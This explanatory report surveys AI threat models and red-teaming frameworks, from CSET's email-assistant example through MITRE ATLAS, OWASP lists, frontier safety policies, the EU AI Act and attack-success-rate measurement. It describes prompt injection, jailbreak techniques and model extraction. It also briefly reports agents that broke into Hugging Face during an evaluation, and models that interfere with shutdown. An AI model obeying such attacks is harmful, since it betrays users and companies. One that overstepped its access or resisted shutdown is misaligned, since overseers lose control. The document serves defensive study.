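# Why AI systems have no standard threat model, and how mature the tools for red-teaming them are

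## Threat models, red teaming and how AI systems are tested

A threat model specifies what a defender wants to protect, from whom, what access and means that opponent has, and what counts as a successful attack. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. Both ideas came to artificial intelligence from computer security, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all include red teaming in their published safety documents. In AI, the term "red teaming" has broadened to include searching for harmful behaviour without an attacker in mind, and testers have not agreed on a common threat model.

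### The parts of a threat model

CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea with a bank that hires a red team to test its vault. The bank must first decide which intruder worries it most. If it fears a burglar who gets past the physical defences, it may give the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades a branch employee to open the vault, it may provide personnel files instead. Lockpicks could spoil the second test, since an employee who saw them would grow suspicious. Even if the vault passes the burglar test, a smooth talker may still be able to get it opened.

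The bank's decision has seven parts. The assets are the things worth protecting, here the contents of the vault. The adversary is whoever might go after them, and the adversary's goals may be theft, damage or disruption. Knowledge is what the adversary knows about the defences, and access is which doors, phone lines or files the adversary can reach. The permitted means are the methods the test allows, such as lockpicks but not explosives. The success criterion is the observable result that everyone agrees to count as a break-in.

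Security specialists group these parts in various ways. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of something, whether a piece of data, an application or a whole environment. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, splits the work into two steps. An analyst picks a framework, which is a set of headings such as the adversary's intent, targeting and capabilities, and then fills it in for the system at hand. None of the existing frameworks met the needs of the programme that commissioned the survey, which dealt with financial firms, so the survey extended one of them. Ordinary computer security has no single threat model either, so the lack of one in AI is not by itself a sign of immaturity.

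Machine-learning researchers have a further reason to write these things down. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, reduced the threat model to assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argued that without them nobody can properly test a claim of security. Consider a developer who announces that an image classifier resists tampering. If the tamperer may do anything at all, the claim is false from the start, because someone who can rewrite the classifier's parameters will always win. If nobody has fixed the limits, the developer can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. The usual remedy is a budget. For an original image x and an altered image x′, an attack counts only if

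D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D measures the distance between the two images and ε is a small number. Under one common choice of D, the attacker may not change any single pixel by more than ε. An attack within the budget now refutes the claim, and an attack that exceeds it, however interesting, does not. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly. Someone disguising a malicious program cares only that it still works and gets past the detector, not that the changes are small. They keep the budget because it is exact, and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

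An attacker with white-box access can see a model's internal parameters, while one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. There are many levels in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender should not rely on hiding the method, but may keep a key secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot deduce it.

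### Two examples, one with an attacker and one without

CSET gives two examples from real red-teaming exercises on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. One is an assistant built into a company's systems, which handles email and has access to private data. The other is a general chatbot with some legal knowledge. CSET describes each by its privileges, the people involved, the vulnerability, the consequences and a possible defence. Both examples are rearranged below under the seven parts, with some gaps filled in.

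| Part | Company email assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Data on the company's finances, customers and plans | The user's money and legal position |
| Adversary | Attackers trying to manipulate the assistant | None |
| Goals | To obtain private data | Nothing hostile: the user wants an answer |
| Knowledge | Some knowledge of the AI system | Perhaps none of AI's risks, or of law |
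| Access | The ability to send the company an email | The chat window |
| Permitted means | Instructions hidden in a message | Ordinary questions |
| Success criterion | The assistant sends company data to the attacker | The chatbot gives false legal information |

CSET notes that users in the second case may face fines and sanctions if they rely on false information in court. But the middle rows of the table fit this case poorly, because nobody is trying to make the chatbot fail, and "success" is an odd word for what the tester is looking for. The remedies also differ, since the email assistant should ignore malicious instructions and alert human staff, whereas the chatbot should decline to give legal advice and point to reputable sources.

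Even for a single system, testing against one threat model is no substitute for testing against another. A tool that hides instructions in emails tests whether outsiders can steal data through an AI assistant. CSET points out that this gives only a partial picture of the risk that the same assistant, working for well-meaning staff, destroys the company's digital infrastructure on its own.

### The main classes of attack

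The malicious email is an example of prompt injection, one of six classes of attack that recur in the literature. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of such attacks, classifies them by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Two of the classes long predate chatbots. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misjudges it, as when small changes to a stop sign make a vision system mistake it for a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, an attacker adds to or changes some of a model's training data. Developers gather much of this data from the open web, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains listed in a dataset and replace their content.

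Other attackers try to extract information. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model carefully chosen queries and uses the answers to work out its design or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. Attackers often use the copy to prepare other attacks, since it gives them close to white-box access. Training-data extraction targets the text a model learned from. A model sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data when prompted with the words that came just before it, and these passages can include people's email addresses and phone numbers.

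A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker may ask the model to play a character without scruples, or write the request in a code that the model can read but its safety training did not cover. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. This works because an LLM receives data and instructions through the same channel. A similar flaw has let attackers slip commands into databases for decades. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack on LLMs indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the overriding instructions.

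Each class of attack requires a different kind of access. Poisoning requires control over some of the training data, and prompt injection requires control over a document the system will read. A jailbreak may need only the chat window that every customer has. Testing a system against one class therefore gives little assurance about the others.

### Security testing and safety testing

False legal advice to an honest user belongs to none of these classes. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude such failures and catalogue only harm caused by an adversary. Whether the legal chatbot can have a threat model at all depends on how one separates safety from security, and researchers do this in more than one way.

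*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. In the paper's analogy, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, and a checksum, a short value computed from the text, lets Bob detect the damage. But a checksum doesn't protect against an attacker who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key. Unintended harm and deliberate attack therefore require different defenses, and a system can have one without the other. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system may guard its records well but give biased results.

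*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, defines safety as protecting the world from the system and security as protecting the system from the world. Both rules put the email assistant under security and the legal chatbot under safety, but they differ on jailbreaks. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code acts on purpose, so Lin and colleagues count the case as a security failure. Khlaaf treats probing a model for harmful outputs as a safety question, because it explores the harm the model may do to others. The same test can therefore fall under either heading, depending on whose definition the tester uses.

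Khlaaf also argues that threat modelling is the wrong tool for the safety half. A safety engineer lists hazards and estimates the severity and likelihood of each under a stated range of operating conditions. A threat is then one type of hazard, and a threat model can be part of the larger assessment. On this view, the legal chatbot needs a hazard analysis. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of case studies and research, uses "threat model" much more loosely, to mean whatever risks the testers are evaluating a model for. That usage covers both of CSET's examples, but it leaves out the adversary and therefore most of the entries that made a claim testable.

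The difference affects how a tester reads a result. An honest user cares how often and how badly the chatbot errs, but for an attacker, a method that works once in ten thousand tries may be good enough, because a program can make the tries. Still, safety testers have a good reason to borrow the attacker's methods. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. A deliberate search has a better chance of finding the failure, and a system that withstands a determined search is less likely to fail by accident.

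### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming goes back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent teams play the attacker against classified computer systems and report the weaknesses they found.

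Red teaming acquired a fairly exact meaning in network security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) describes a team that simulates an adversary's attacks to help defenders protect their systems under real working conditions. Khlaaf stresses that the exercise tests the organisation as well as its machines, including whether staff can detect the intrusion and respond to it.

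AI red teams existed before the current chatbots. Microsoft's began with conventional security flaws and inputs that evade older machine-learning models, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It widened its scope as models gained new abilities, accepted images and sound, and received access to outside tools. The popular meaning of "red teaming" comes more from DEF CON, a hacker conference where in August 2023 thousands of people signed up to test eight language models by writing prompts. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) cited experts who thought this exercise was closer to stress testing than to a cyber red team's work, and added that it left out all AI systems other than language models.

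The term "red teaming" had therefore widened to include harms that need no attacker, such as false or offensive answers, while the work itself had often narrowed to prompting a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues regret the narrowing, because they see red teaming as a way of questioning a project from its conception, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all.

Later attempts to define AI red teaming have made limited progress. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), written after the next DEF CON, reported some gain in clarity but remaining doubts about how to do red teaming and what it can achieve. Participants at a workshop that December generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, and acknowledged that the field has no best practices for it (CSET, 2025). Some people, however, hold that safety-focused tests need not imitate an adversary. According to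 *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the discipline lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, although existing practice suggests that its main aim is coverage, which means identifying all the ways a system could do harm. This is more demanding than finding the single weakness an attacker needs.

### How automated tools run a test

A person can red-team a chatbot with a keyboard and some patience, but there are now many software tools for the job. Those that run tests automatically share a basic loop:

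1. A source supplies the attacks. It may be a fixed list of prompts, or a program that rewrites them, for instance by adding a request that the reply begin with "Sure". It may also be a second AI model, which reads each reply and revises its next attempt.
2. The tool sends each attack to the target, which may be a bare model or the whole system around it. The target's settings matter, including its standing instructions and how much randomness its replies contain.
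3. A scorer decides whether the attack succeeded. The scorer may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another AI model.
4. The tool writes a report, which may hold a log of every prompt and reply, summary figures, or both.

For the email assistant, the source would write messages with hidden instructions, and the target would be the assistant together with a mailbox of invented company data. The scorer could be a simple rule that checks for any of that data in outgoing mail. The legal chatbot is harder to score, because scoring its answers requires knowledge of the law and a decision about how wrong an answer must be to count as a failure. Such choices amount to a threat model built into the tool, as CSET observes, and it may not match the one the testers have in mind.

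Many reports give prominence to the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the scorer judges the attacks to have met:

ASR = goals judged met ÷ goals attempted

Suppose a tester has 100 goals that the target should refuse. The scorer marks 65 of them as met with one jailbreak method, an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.65, and 40 with another, an ASR of 0.40. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses these rates to distinguish reporting that the scorer recorded more successes for the first method from concluding that the first method is better. That conclusion is a judgement about attacks and systems beyond the test, and it holds only if the two rates estimate comparable things and the scorer's verdicts are sound.

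Attack success rates (ASRs) are even harder to compare when the tests assume different attackers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, gives the example of a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training and a patch that degrades a system's performance on its task. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks, so comparing them does not show a buyer which system is safer. Even an ASR of zero does not rule out weaknesses, because red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but, according to CSET's workshop summary, cannot guarantee that a system has none.

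The first question for the evidence is why AI has no standard threat model: whether the field is still too young, or whether systems as different as an email assistant and a legal chatbot could never share one. The second is why skill at red teaming is rare when anyone can type at a chatbot. The third is how far testers can trust tools that often use one AI model to judge another.

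## What the published frameworks each count as a threat

By late 2026 about a dozen published documents gave AI testers something close to a standard. They largely use the same names for attacks, but they differ on who the adversary is, what needs protecting and when an attack has succeeded. A list of attacks is not a threat model until it specifies those three things. Some of the documents catalogue attacks or rank risks, while others set out a test procedure, a legal duty or a level of capability at which a developer must act.

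### Catalogues of attacks

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is the nearest thing to a common vocabulary. The US non-profit MITRE maintains it and uses the same layout as ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at one stage, with the techniques for achieving it listed below. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The two new ones are gaining access to a model, which can range from sending it queries to having its parameters, and preparing an attack on it, for example by building a copy to practise on.

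One case study describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked a model that approved or denied requests for cloud resources. Without touching the code, the team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. ATLAS breaks such an attack into numbered techniques so other companies can check whether they would have noticed each step.

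ATLAS describes attackers by what they do. A company cannot tell from it whether to prepare for an amateur or a foreign intelligence service, or how often attackers use a given technique. MITRE has partly addressed the question of frequency by giving each technique a maturity label since September 2025. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the label "feasible" marks techniques that have worked in research or academic settings.

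NIST's taxonomy of attacks, whose latest edition Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025, is more useful for stating what an attacker wants. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev gives four goals: to disrupt access to a model, to make it produce incorrect output, to learn about its training data or parameters, and to get around the owner's restrictions on its use. The last goal, misuse, differs from the others because the model may be working well and helping its user, and the person harmed may never have used it. The four goals define success only in outline, so a tester still has to decide how wrong an output must be, or how much of a restriction the attacker must defeat.

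### OWASP's risk lists and testing manual

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of the worst flaws in web software, publishes a similar Top 10 for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 ranking:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or freedom to act than the job needs
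4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, meaning use that runs up costs or blocks other users
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect how a system stores and looks up text
10. Improper output handling

OWASP's list includes problems that can occur without an attacker. Its misinformation entry covers false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a decision, and that output can result from an ambiguous question or the model's own errors. The entry therefore covers the legal chatbot from the previous section, which NIST's taxonomy does not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's prompt injection entry also includes legitimate users whose input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not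 intend.

OWASP also ranks risks differently from the way an insurer would. For the 2026 edition of its list, it compared practitioners' views with records of thousands of incidents (OWASP, 2026). Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried.

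A separate OWASP Top 10 covers agents, AI systems that take actions through tools. Its entries include hijacking an agent's goal, abusing its identity and privileges, and getting it to run unexpected code, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to one common method of connecting models to tools. *MCP-38* also describes the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after a user has come to rely on it. This threat falls under several entries on the OWASP list but matches none precisely, which makes the list less useful to an engineer who has to fix the problem.

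In October 2026 OWASP supplemented its lists with a testing procedure. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the July draft in more detail. In that draft, the team sets its objectives and rules during planning. It then maps every point at which someone could reach or influence the system, and matches known attack catalogues to those points to produce a test plan. For reporting, the draft offered measures such as the attack success rate (ASR) and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

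The manual covers security, safety and robustness, and it applies to models, applications and agents. It can cover this much because it leaves the central choices to the test team. Two teams could follow all eight phases on the same product and report no findings in common if one looked for data theft and the other for dangerous medical advice.

### Thresholds set by the developers

The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from the damage a model could do, or help someone do, to the world. Each developer names a dangerous capability, tests whether a model has it, and ties safeguards to the result. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. In biology, a model reached the "High" level if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known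 threat. The framework covered only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, came closer to a conventional security test. Once a model passed the threshold for help with weapons, Anthropic had to show through red teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were very unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. This requirement specified an adversary, a level of access and a success criterion, although testers could easily disagree about what "greatly" means. The policy separately required Anthropic to protect the model's parameters from theft.

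Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also covered malicious users and theft. But it counted the AI itself as a possible threat too, because a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct it, change it or shut it down.

Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) had already noticed, in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, that the early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies used different methods and definitions. They wanted NIST to help the developers converge, partly so that each company would not have to repeat the same threat modelling. They describe a threat model as a causal story of how an AI system leads to a catastrophe through specific capabilities, actors and vulnerabilities. Carlini's distance budget is also called a threat model, but a tester could not use it in place of such a story, or the reverse.

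### Laws and formal standards

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing, but only for general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, and conduct and document the adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks, but the article does not specify an adversary. A Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show compliance, lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide for themselves how much of each risk is acceptable.

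Article 15 of the same Act defines threats more traditionally. It requires high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to change a system's use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The Act therefore contains two notions of what testers should look for. CEN's draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, *prEN 18282*, is meant to support the Act and went out for formal comment in May 2026.

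*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, is one of two general security standards for AI that are already complete. It sets out 13 principles, from design to the disposal of old models, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. Read literally, this excludes a rival who copies a model by sending it questions and recording its correct answers, a case that NIST's taxonomy includes.

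The other standard is ISO/IEC 27090, which the international standards bodies published in October 2026 after four years of work. It gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. The consultancy site ISO27001security points out in its commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, that the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. The standard also considers threats to the owner of an AI system rather than to people someone else might use the system to harm.

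| Document | What it is | Adversary | What it protects | Does it define a successful attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack catalogue | Anyone who attacks an AI system | The system, its model and its data | No, though case studies record outcomes |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Taxonomy | Attackers, sorted by goal, capability and knowledge | Availability, correct output, privacy and limits on use | In outline, through four goals |
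| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Ranked risk list | Attackers, careless users or nobody | The application, its data and budget, and people who rely on it | No |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Risk list | Mainly people who hijack or abuse an agent | The agent and whatever it can reach | No |
| OWASP red-teaming manual | Test procedure | The test team chooses | The test team chooses | It offers measures, and the team sets objectives |
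| Anthropic's policy (May 2025) | Capability thresholds | People seeking catastrophic misuse, and thieves | The public and the model's parameters | Yes for catastrophic misuse, in words |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Capability thresholds | Malicious users, and a model beyond control | The public | It defines dangerous capabilities instead |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Capability thresholds | Malicious users, thieves and the model itself | The public | It defines dangerous capabilities instead |
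| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Legal duty with a voluntary code | None named in the Article; the Code adds misuse and loss of control | Health, safety, rights and society | No, and signatories set acceptable risk |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security requirements | People who manipulate models or their data | AI systems over their whole life | It defines an attempt |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security guidance | Deliberate, capable attackers | The owner's system | It describes the consequences of each attack |

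### The email assistant under three frameworks

A tester would examine the company email assistant from the previous section, or the model inside it, differently depending on whether they used ATLAS, OWASP's material or OpenAI's framework.

With MITRE ATLAS, the tester would go through the tactics in order and ask what an outsider with only an email address could do at each stage. The attacker might first find out which assistant the company uses, then plant hidden instructions using a variant of prompt injection that lies dormant until a later event triggers it. The attacker would then send the data out through the assistant's own email access, which ATLAS lists as exfiltration through an agent's tools. Following this chain should reveal weaknesses that testing with a single malicious email would miss, such as instructions that do nothing until the finance director asks for a quarterly summary.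 ATLAS has no technique for failures without an attacker, such as when the assistant misreads an honest request and deletes a mailbox, or reports the wrong price from a contract.

OWASP's list would add both of those failures to the test, as excessive agency and misinformation. It would also add a check on whether somebody could run up the company's bill by sending the assistant very long messages. OWASP's web page *AI Red Teaming* counts a prompt injection as successful when the model acts on the injected instructions, whereas the company counted it as successful when data reached the attacker. Suppose a tester sends 100 malicious emails, the assistant starts to obey 30 of them, and a filter on outgoing mail stops all but 2. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0.30 by OWASP's rule and 0.02 by the company's. Both figures are correct, but the first helps the engineer who maintains the model's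 defences, and the second helps the manager who decides whether the assistant stays in use. OWASP does ask testers to record how far an injection got and what it made possible, which would explain the gap. But the list has no profile of the attacker, so it gives no guidance on whether 100 emails is a realistic effort or a weak one.

OpenAI's framework would hardly cover the assistant itself. OpenAI would test the underlying model, before any company had connected it to a mailbox, to see whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, attack well-defended networks or speed up AI research. The theft of one firm's customer list falls far below the framework's definition of severe harm. A model could therefore stay under every threshold and still forward the company's accounts to anyone who hid the request in white text on a white background. The framework does cover a risk that a test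 of the mailbox would never reveal, which is that an employee might use the same model to plan an attack on somebody else.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way. The model's developer may have to do adversarial testing under Article 55, but the firm that installs the assistant does not take on that duty merely by using it, and an ordinary email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act. Everyone involved could meet their obligations without anyone having tested the assistant against the malicious email.

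### Why the frameworks do not merge

Ee and colleagues distinguish failures that affect the model, as when an attacker compromises the AI system itself, from failures that affect the world, as when someone uses a capable model to attack other people. ISO/IEC 27090 is about the first kind, and the developers' frameworks are mostly about the second. This distinction explains much of the difficulty with the simplest proposal, which would be to combine OWASP's risks, ATLAS's techniques and the developers' thresholds in one standard. A combined standard could cover both kinds of failure, but it would have no fixed asset to protect. OWASP's manual is already this broad, and each team that uses it must write a threat model before it can start.

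The adversary also changes, and so does the behaviour testers should want. When a stranger hides instructions in an email, the employee is the victim, and the assistant should obey the employee and ignore the stranger. When the employee tries to jailbreak the assistant, the employee is the adversary, and the assistant should refuse. When an agent pursues an aim of its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, neither the employee nor a stranger need have done anything wrong. A tester can specify and limit an outsider's access, but an agent already holds the passwords and permissions its job requires, so the usual question of how the adversary got in does not arise.

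A threat model must also specify the target. Article 55 refers to testing the model, whereas the OWASP lists concern the application around it. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine, where tests of the language model alone will not reveal failures that arise between the parts. Such tests also give an incomplete picture of misuse, because how much a language model helps a hacker depends on both the hacker's skill and the network under attack, and a red team testing only the model has no network to attack. Sinha and colleagues, who see AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, complain that AI teams often test the model while ignoring easier routes to the same end. But a developer cannot test a customer's mailbox, and the customer usually cannot inspect the model, so each can fill in only part of the threat model. A single standard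 would not give either of them the missing access.

Harm also depends on the deployment. An assistant that reveals an employee's salary is doing its job if the user is a payroll clerk, but has caused a breach if the user is an outsider. The reply may be identical in both cases, so no scorer could tell them apart from the text alone. This is why OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* has testers define their objectives and study the use case before they identify threats. Defences also depend on the deployment. According to Vassilev's slides, accuracy and resistance to attack can conflict, and an organisation has to choose its priorities based on the system and its use.

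Developers considering the same harm may disagree about whether it belongs in a framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would handle the subject by other means. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, and the EU's Code of Practice makes it one of the four risks that signatories must assess. A better test would not settle these disagreements, because they are not about facts. CSET notes that a company planning a red-team exercise is predicting what its model will do to the world, and that commercial developers and national security bodies start from different concerns. A commercial team may want to prevent false answers and banned content, while a security agency may care only about society-wide harm.

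Finally, the catalogues grow faster than committees can update formal standards. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of what AI insurance covers, counted 84 in the November release, and by the following May there were about 101. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and describes a large expansion for agents. Some of this growth reflects more contributors rather than more attacks. When ETSI's standard came out in December 2025, it still cited the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy and the 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework, though newer versions of both had existed for months. Ee and colleagues expected this problem and advised NIST to specify what tests should establish rather than how to run them, because rigid methods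 soon become obsolete.

Only two of these obstacles, the pace of change and some of the confusion over terms, seem to exist because the field is young. An older field would still have to distinguish outsiders from employees, and a model from the setting where it is deployed.

### How far the comparison with conventional security holds

Conventional security manages without a universal threat model because it has shared methods for writing individual ones. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. An analyst draws the parts of a system and the data that flows between them, then checks each part for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A bank and a hospital can both use STRIDE and produce quite different threat models. ATT&CK then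 supplies the techniques that real intruders use. MITRE (2026) describes it as a common language for defence and does not claim that every organisation faces the same enemy.

On this view, AI is quickly following the normal path. OWASP's manual corresponds to STRIDE, ATLAS to ATT&CK, and the Top 10 lists to OWASP's older lists for web software. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that AI security has converged on a small set of authoritative catalogues, chiefly ATLAS and the OWASP lists. The paper also includes a rule of thumb by the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against any system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An engineer can see without running a test that the email assistant has all three.

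There is good evidence that the catalogues are compatible. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for AI models offered as online services, placed OWASP's risks and ATLAS's techniques under the same security goals. Prompt injection, data leakage and excessive use of resources had entries in both catalogues. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) mapped OWASP's risks for language models to categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a long-standing catalogue of software flaws. OWASP now publishes such mappings itself. Sixteen organisations, including banks and a hospital group, contributed to the recent work on ATLAS. ATT&CK, which covers conventional attacks, added techniques that target or use AI in its October 2026 edition, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Microsoft's red team has its own internal ontology, but conventional security firms keep private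 schemes too.

STRIDE even works on the email assistant. An email forged to look like it came from a manager is spoofing, leaked accounts are information disclosure, and a stranger's text gaining an employee's authority is elevation of privilege. In late 2026, a company could write a defensible threat model for this product with existing tools. The parallel is therefore sound for attacks by outsiders on deployed applications.

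ATLAS rests on weaker evidence than ATT&CK, which grew out of observed intrusions. CyberDefenders describes ATLAS's case studies as real attacks on real systems, yet its guide opens with an exercise Microsoft ran against itself. Such exercises can prove that an attack works, but they cannot show which attacks criminals prefer. ATLAS's maturity labels at least distinguish exercises from real-world attacks. OWASP's 2026 list has the same limitation, because the incident records would have left off the risk that experts rank first.

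The parallel also weakens when testers have to report what happened. OWASP observes that a conventional intruder usually either obtains access or does not, while an AI system may comply only partly, or only after repeated attempts. Conventional results can be ambiguous too, since a slow website may or may not count as denial of service, but two testers who both report a stolen administrator password mean much the same thing. The catalogues have standardised the names of AI attacks, but nobody has yet standardised the results. Two testers can therefore report the same ATLAS technique number when one saw the model begin to obey and the other saw data leak, and the number will not show the difference.

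Even when frameworks list the same threat, they may not share a remedy for it. *From Models to Services* found that OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance all list the abuse of computing resources as a risk, but that none of the defences it had classified addressed that risk. For prompt injection, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. This is sensible engineering, and conventional security has similar practices, but it doesn't fix the vulnerability as a patch would.

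The comparison hardly applies to safety failures. None of STRIDE's six categories fits the legal chatbot. Khlaaf recommends hazard analysis for such cases. The method is well established, but analysts must list the hazards and operating conditions for each use. The developers' frameworks have adopted a version of this approach for catastrophic risks, but there is less agreement on ordinary risks.

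The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun work on the missing procedure, a technical specification on red teaming called TS 42119-7. It is planned to include definitions, methods for planning and running a test, and guidance on identifying risks and routes of attack. DIN, the German standards institute, gives April 2025 as the start of the work on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, and still lists the document as a project. Because the planned scope covers AI of every kind, the specification could require all testers to state their adversary and their success criterion. That would make reports much easier to compare, but the company with the email assistant would still have to choose its own adversary and criterion.

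## What measurement theory and statistics show about testing without a shared threat model

The email assistant in the previous section had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.30 by OWASP's rule and 0.02 by the company's, on the same 100 emails. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, explain that cases like this arise because an ASR is an estimate, and there is no definite quantity for it to estimate until the testers settle on a threat model. They draw on statistics and on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure concepts, such as democracy, that people define in conflicting ways.

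### The quantity behind an attack success rate

A medical trial reports how many of its patients were alive after three years. Doctors use that figure to estimate the chance that future patients of the same kind will survive that long. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the *estimand*. If researchers compared three-year survival on the old drug with two-year survival on the new one, the two figures would have different estimands, and recruiting more patients would not make them comparable.

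In a jailbreak test, the estimand is the probability that an attack achieves its goal, which Chouldechova and colleagues write as α. Its value depends on what they call a probabilistic threat model:

M = (s, D, C)

The success criterion s takes a request and the system's response, and returns 1 if the response is behaviour the testers want to rule out and 0 otherwise. D is a distribution of goals, which sets which harmful requests matter and how much weight each one carries. This D is unrelated to the distance D in the earlier image example. C is the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, information and resources. Testers also need a rule for combining the results of multiple attempts, such as whether one success in many tries is enough for a goal to count as met.

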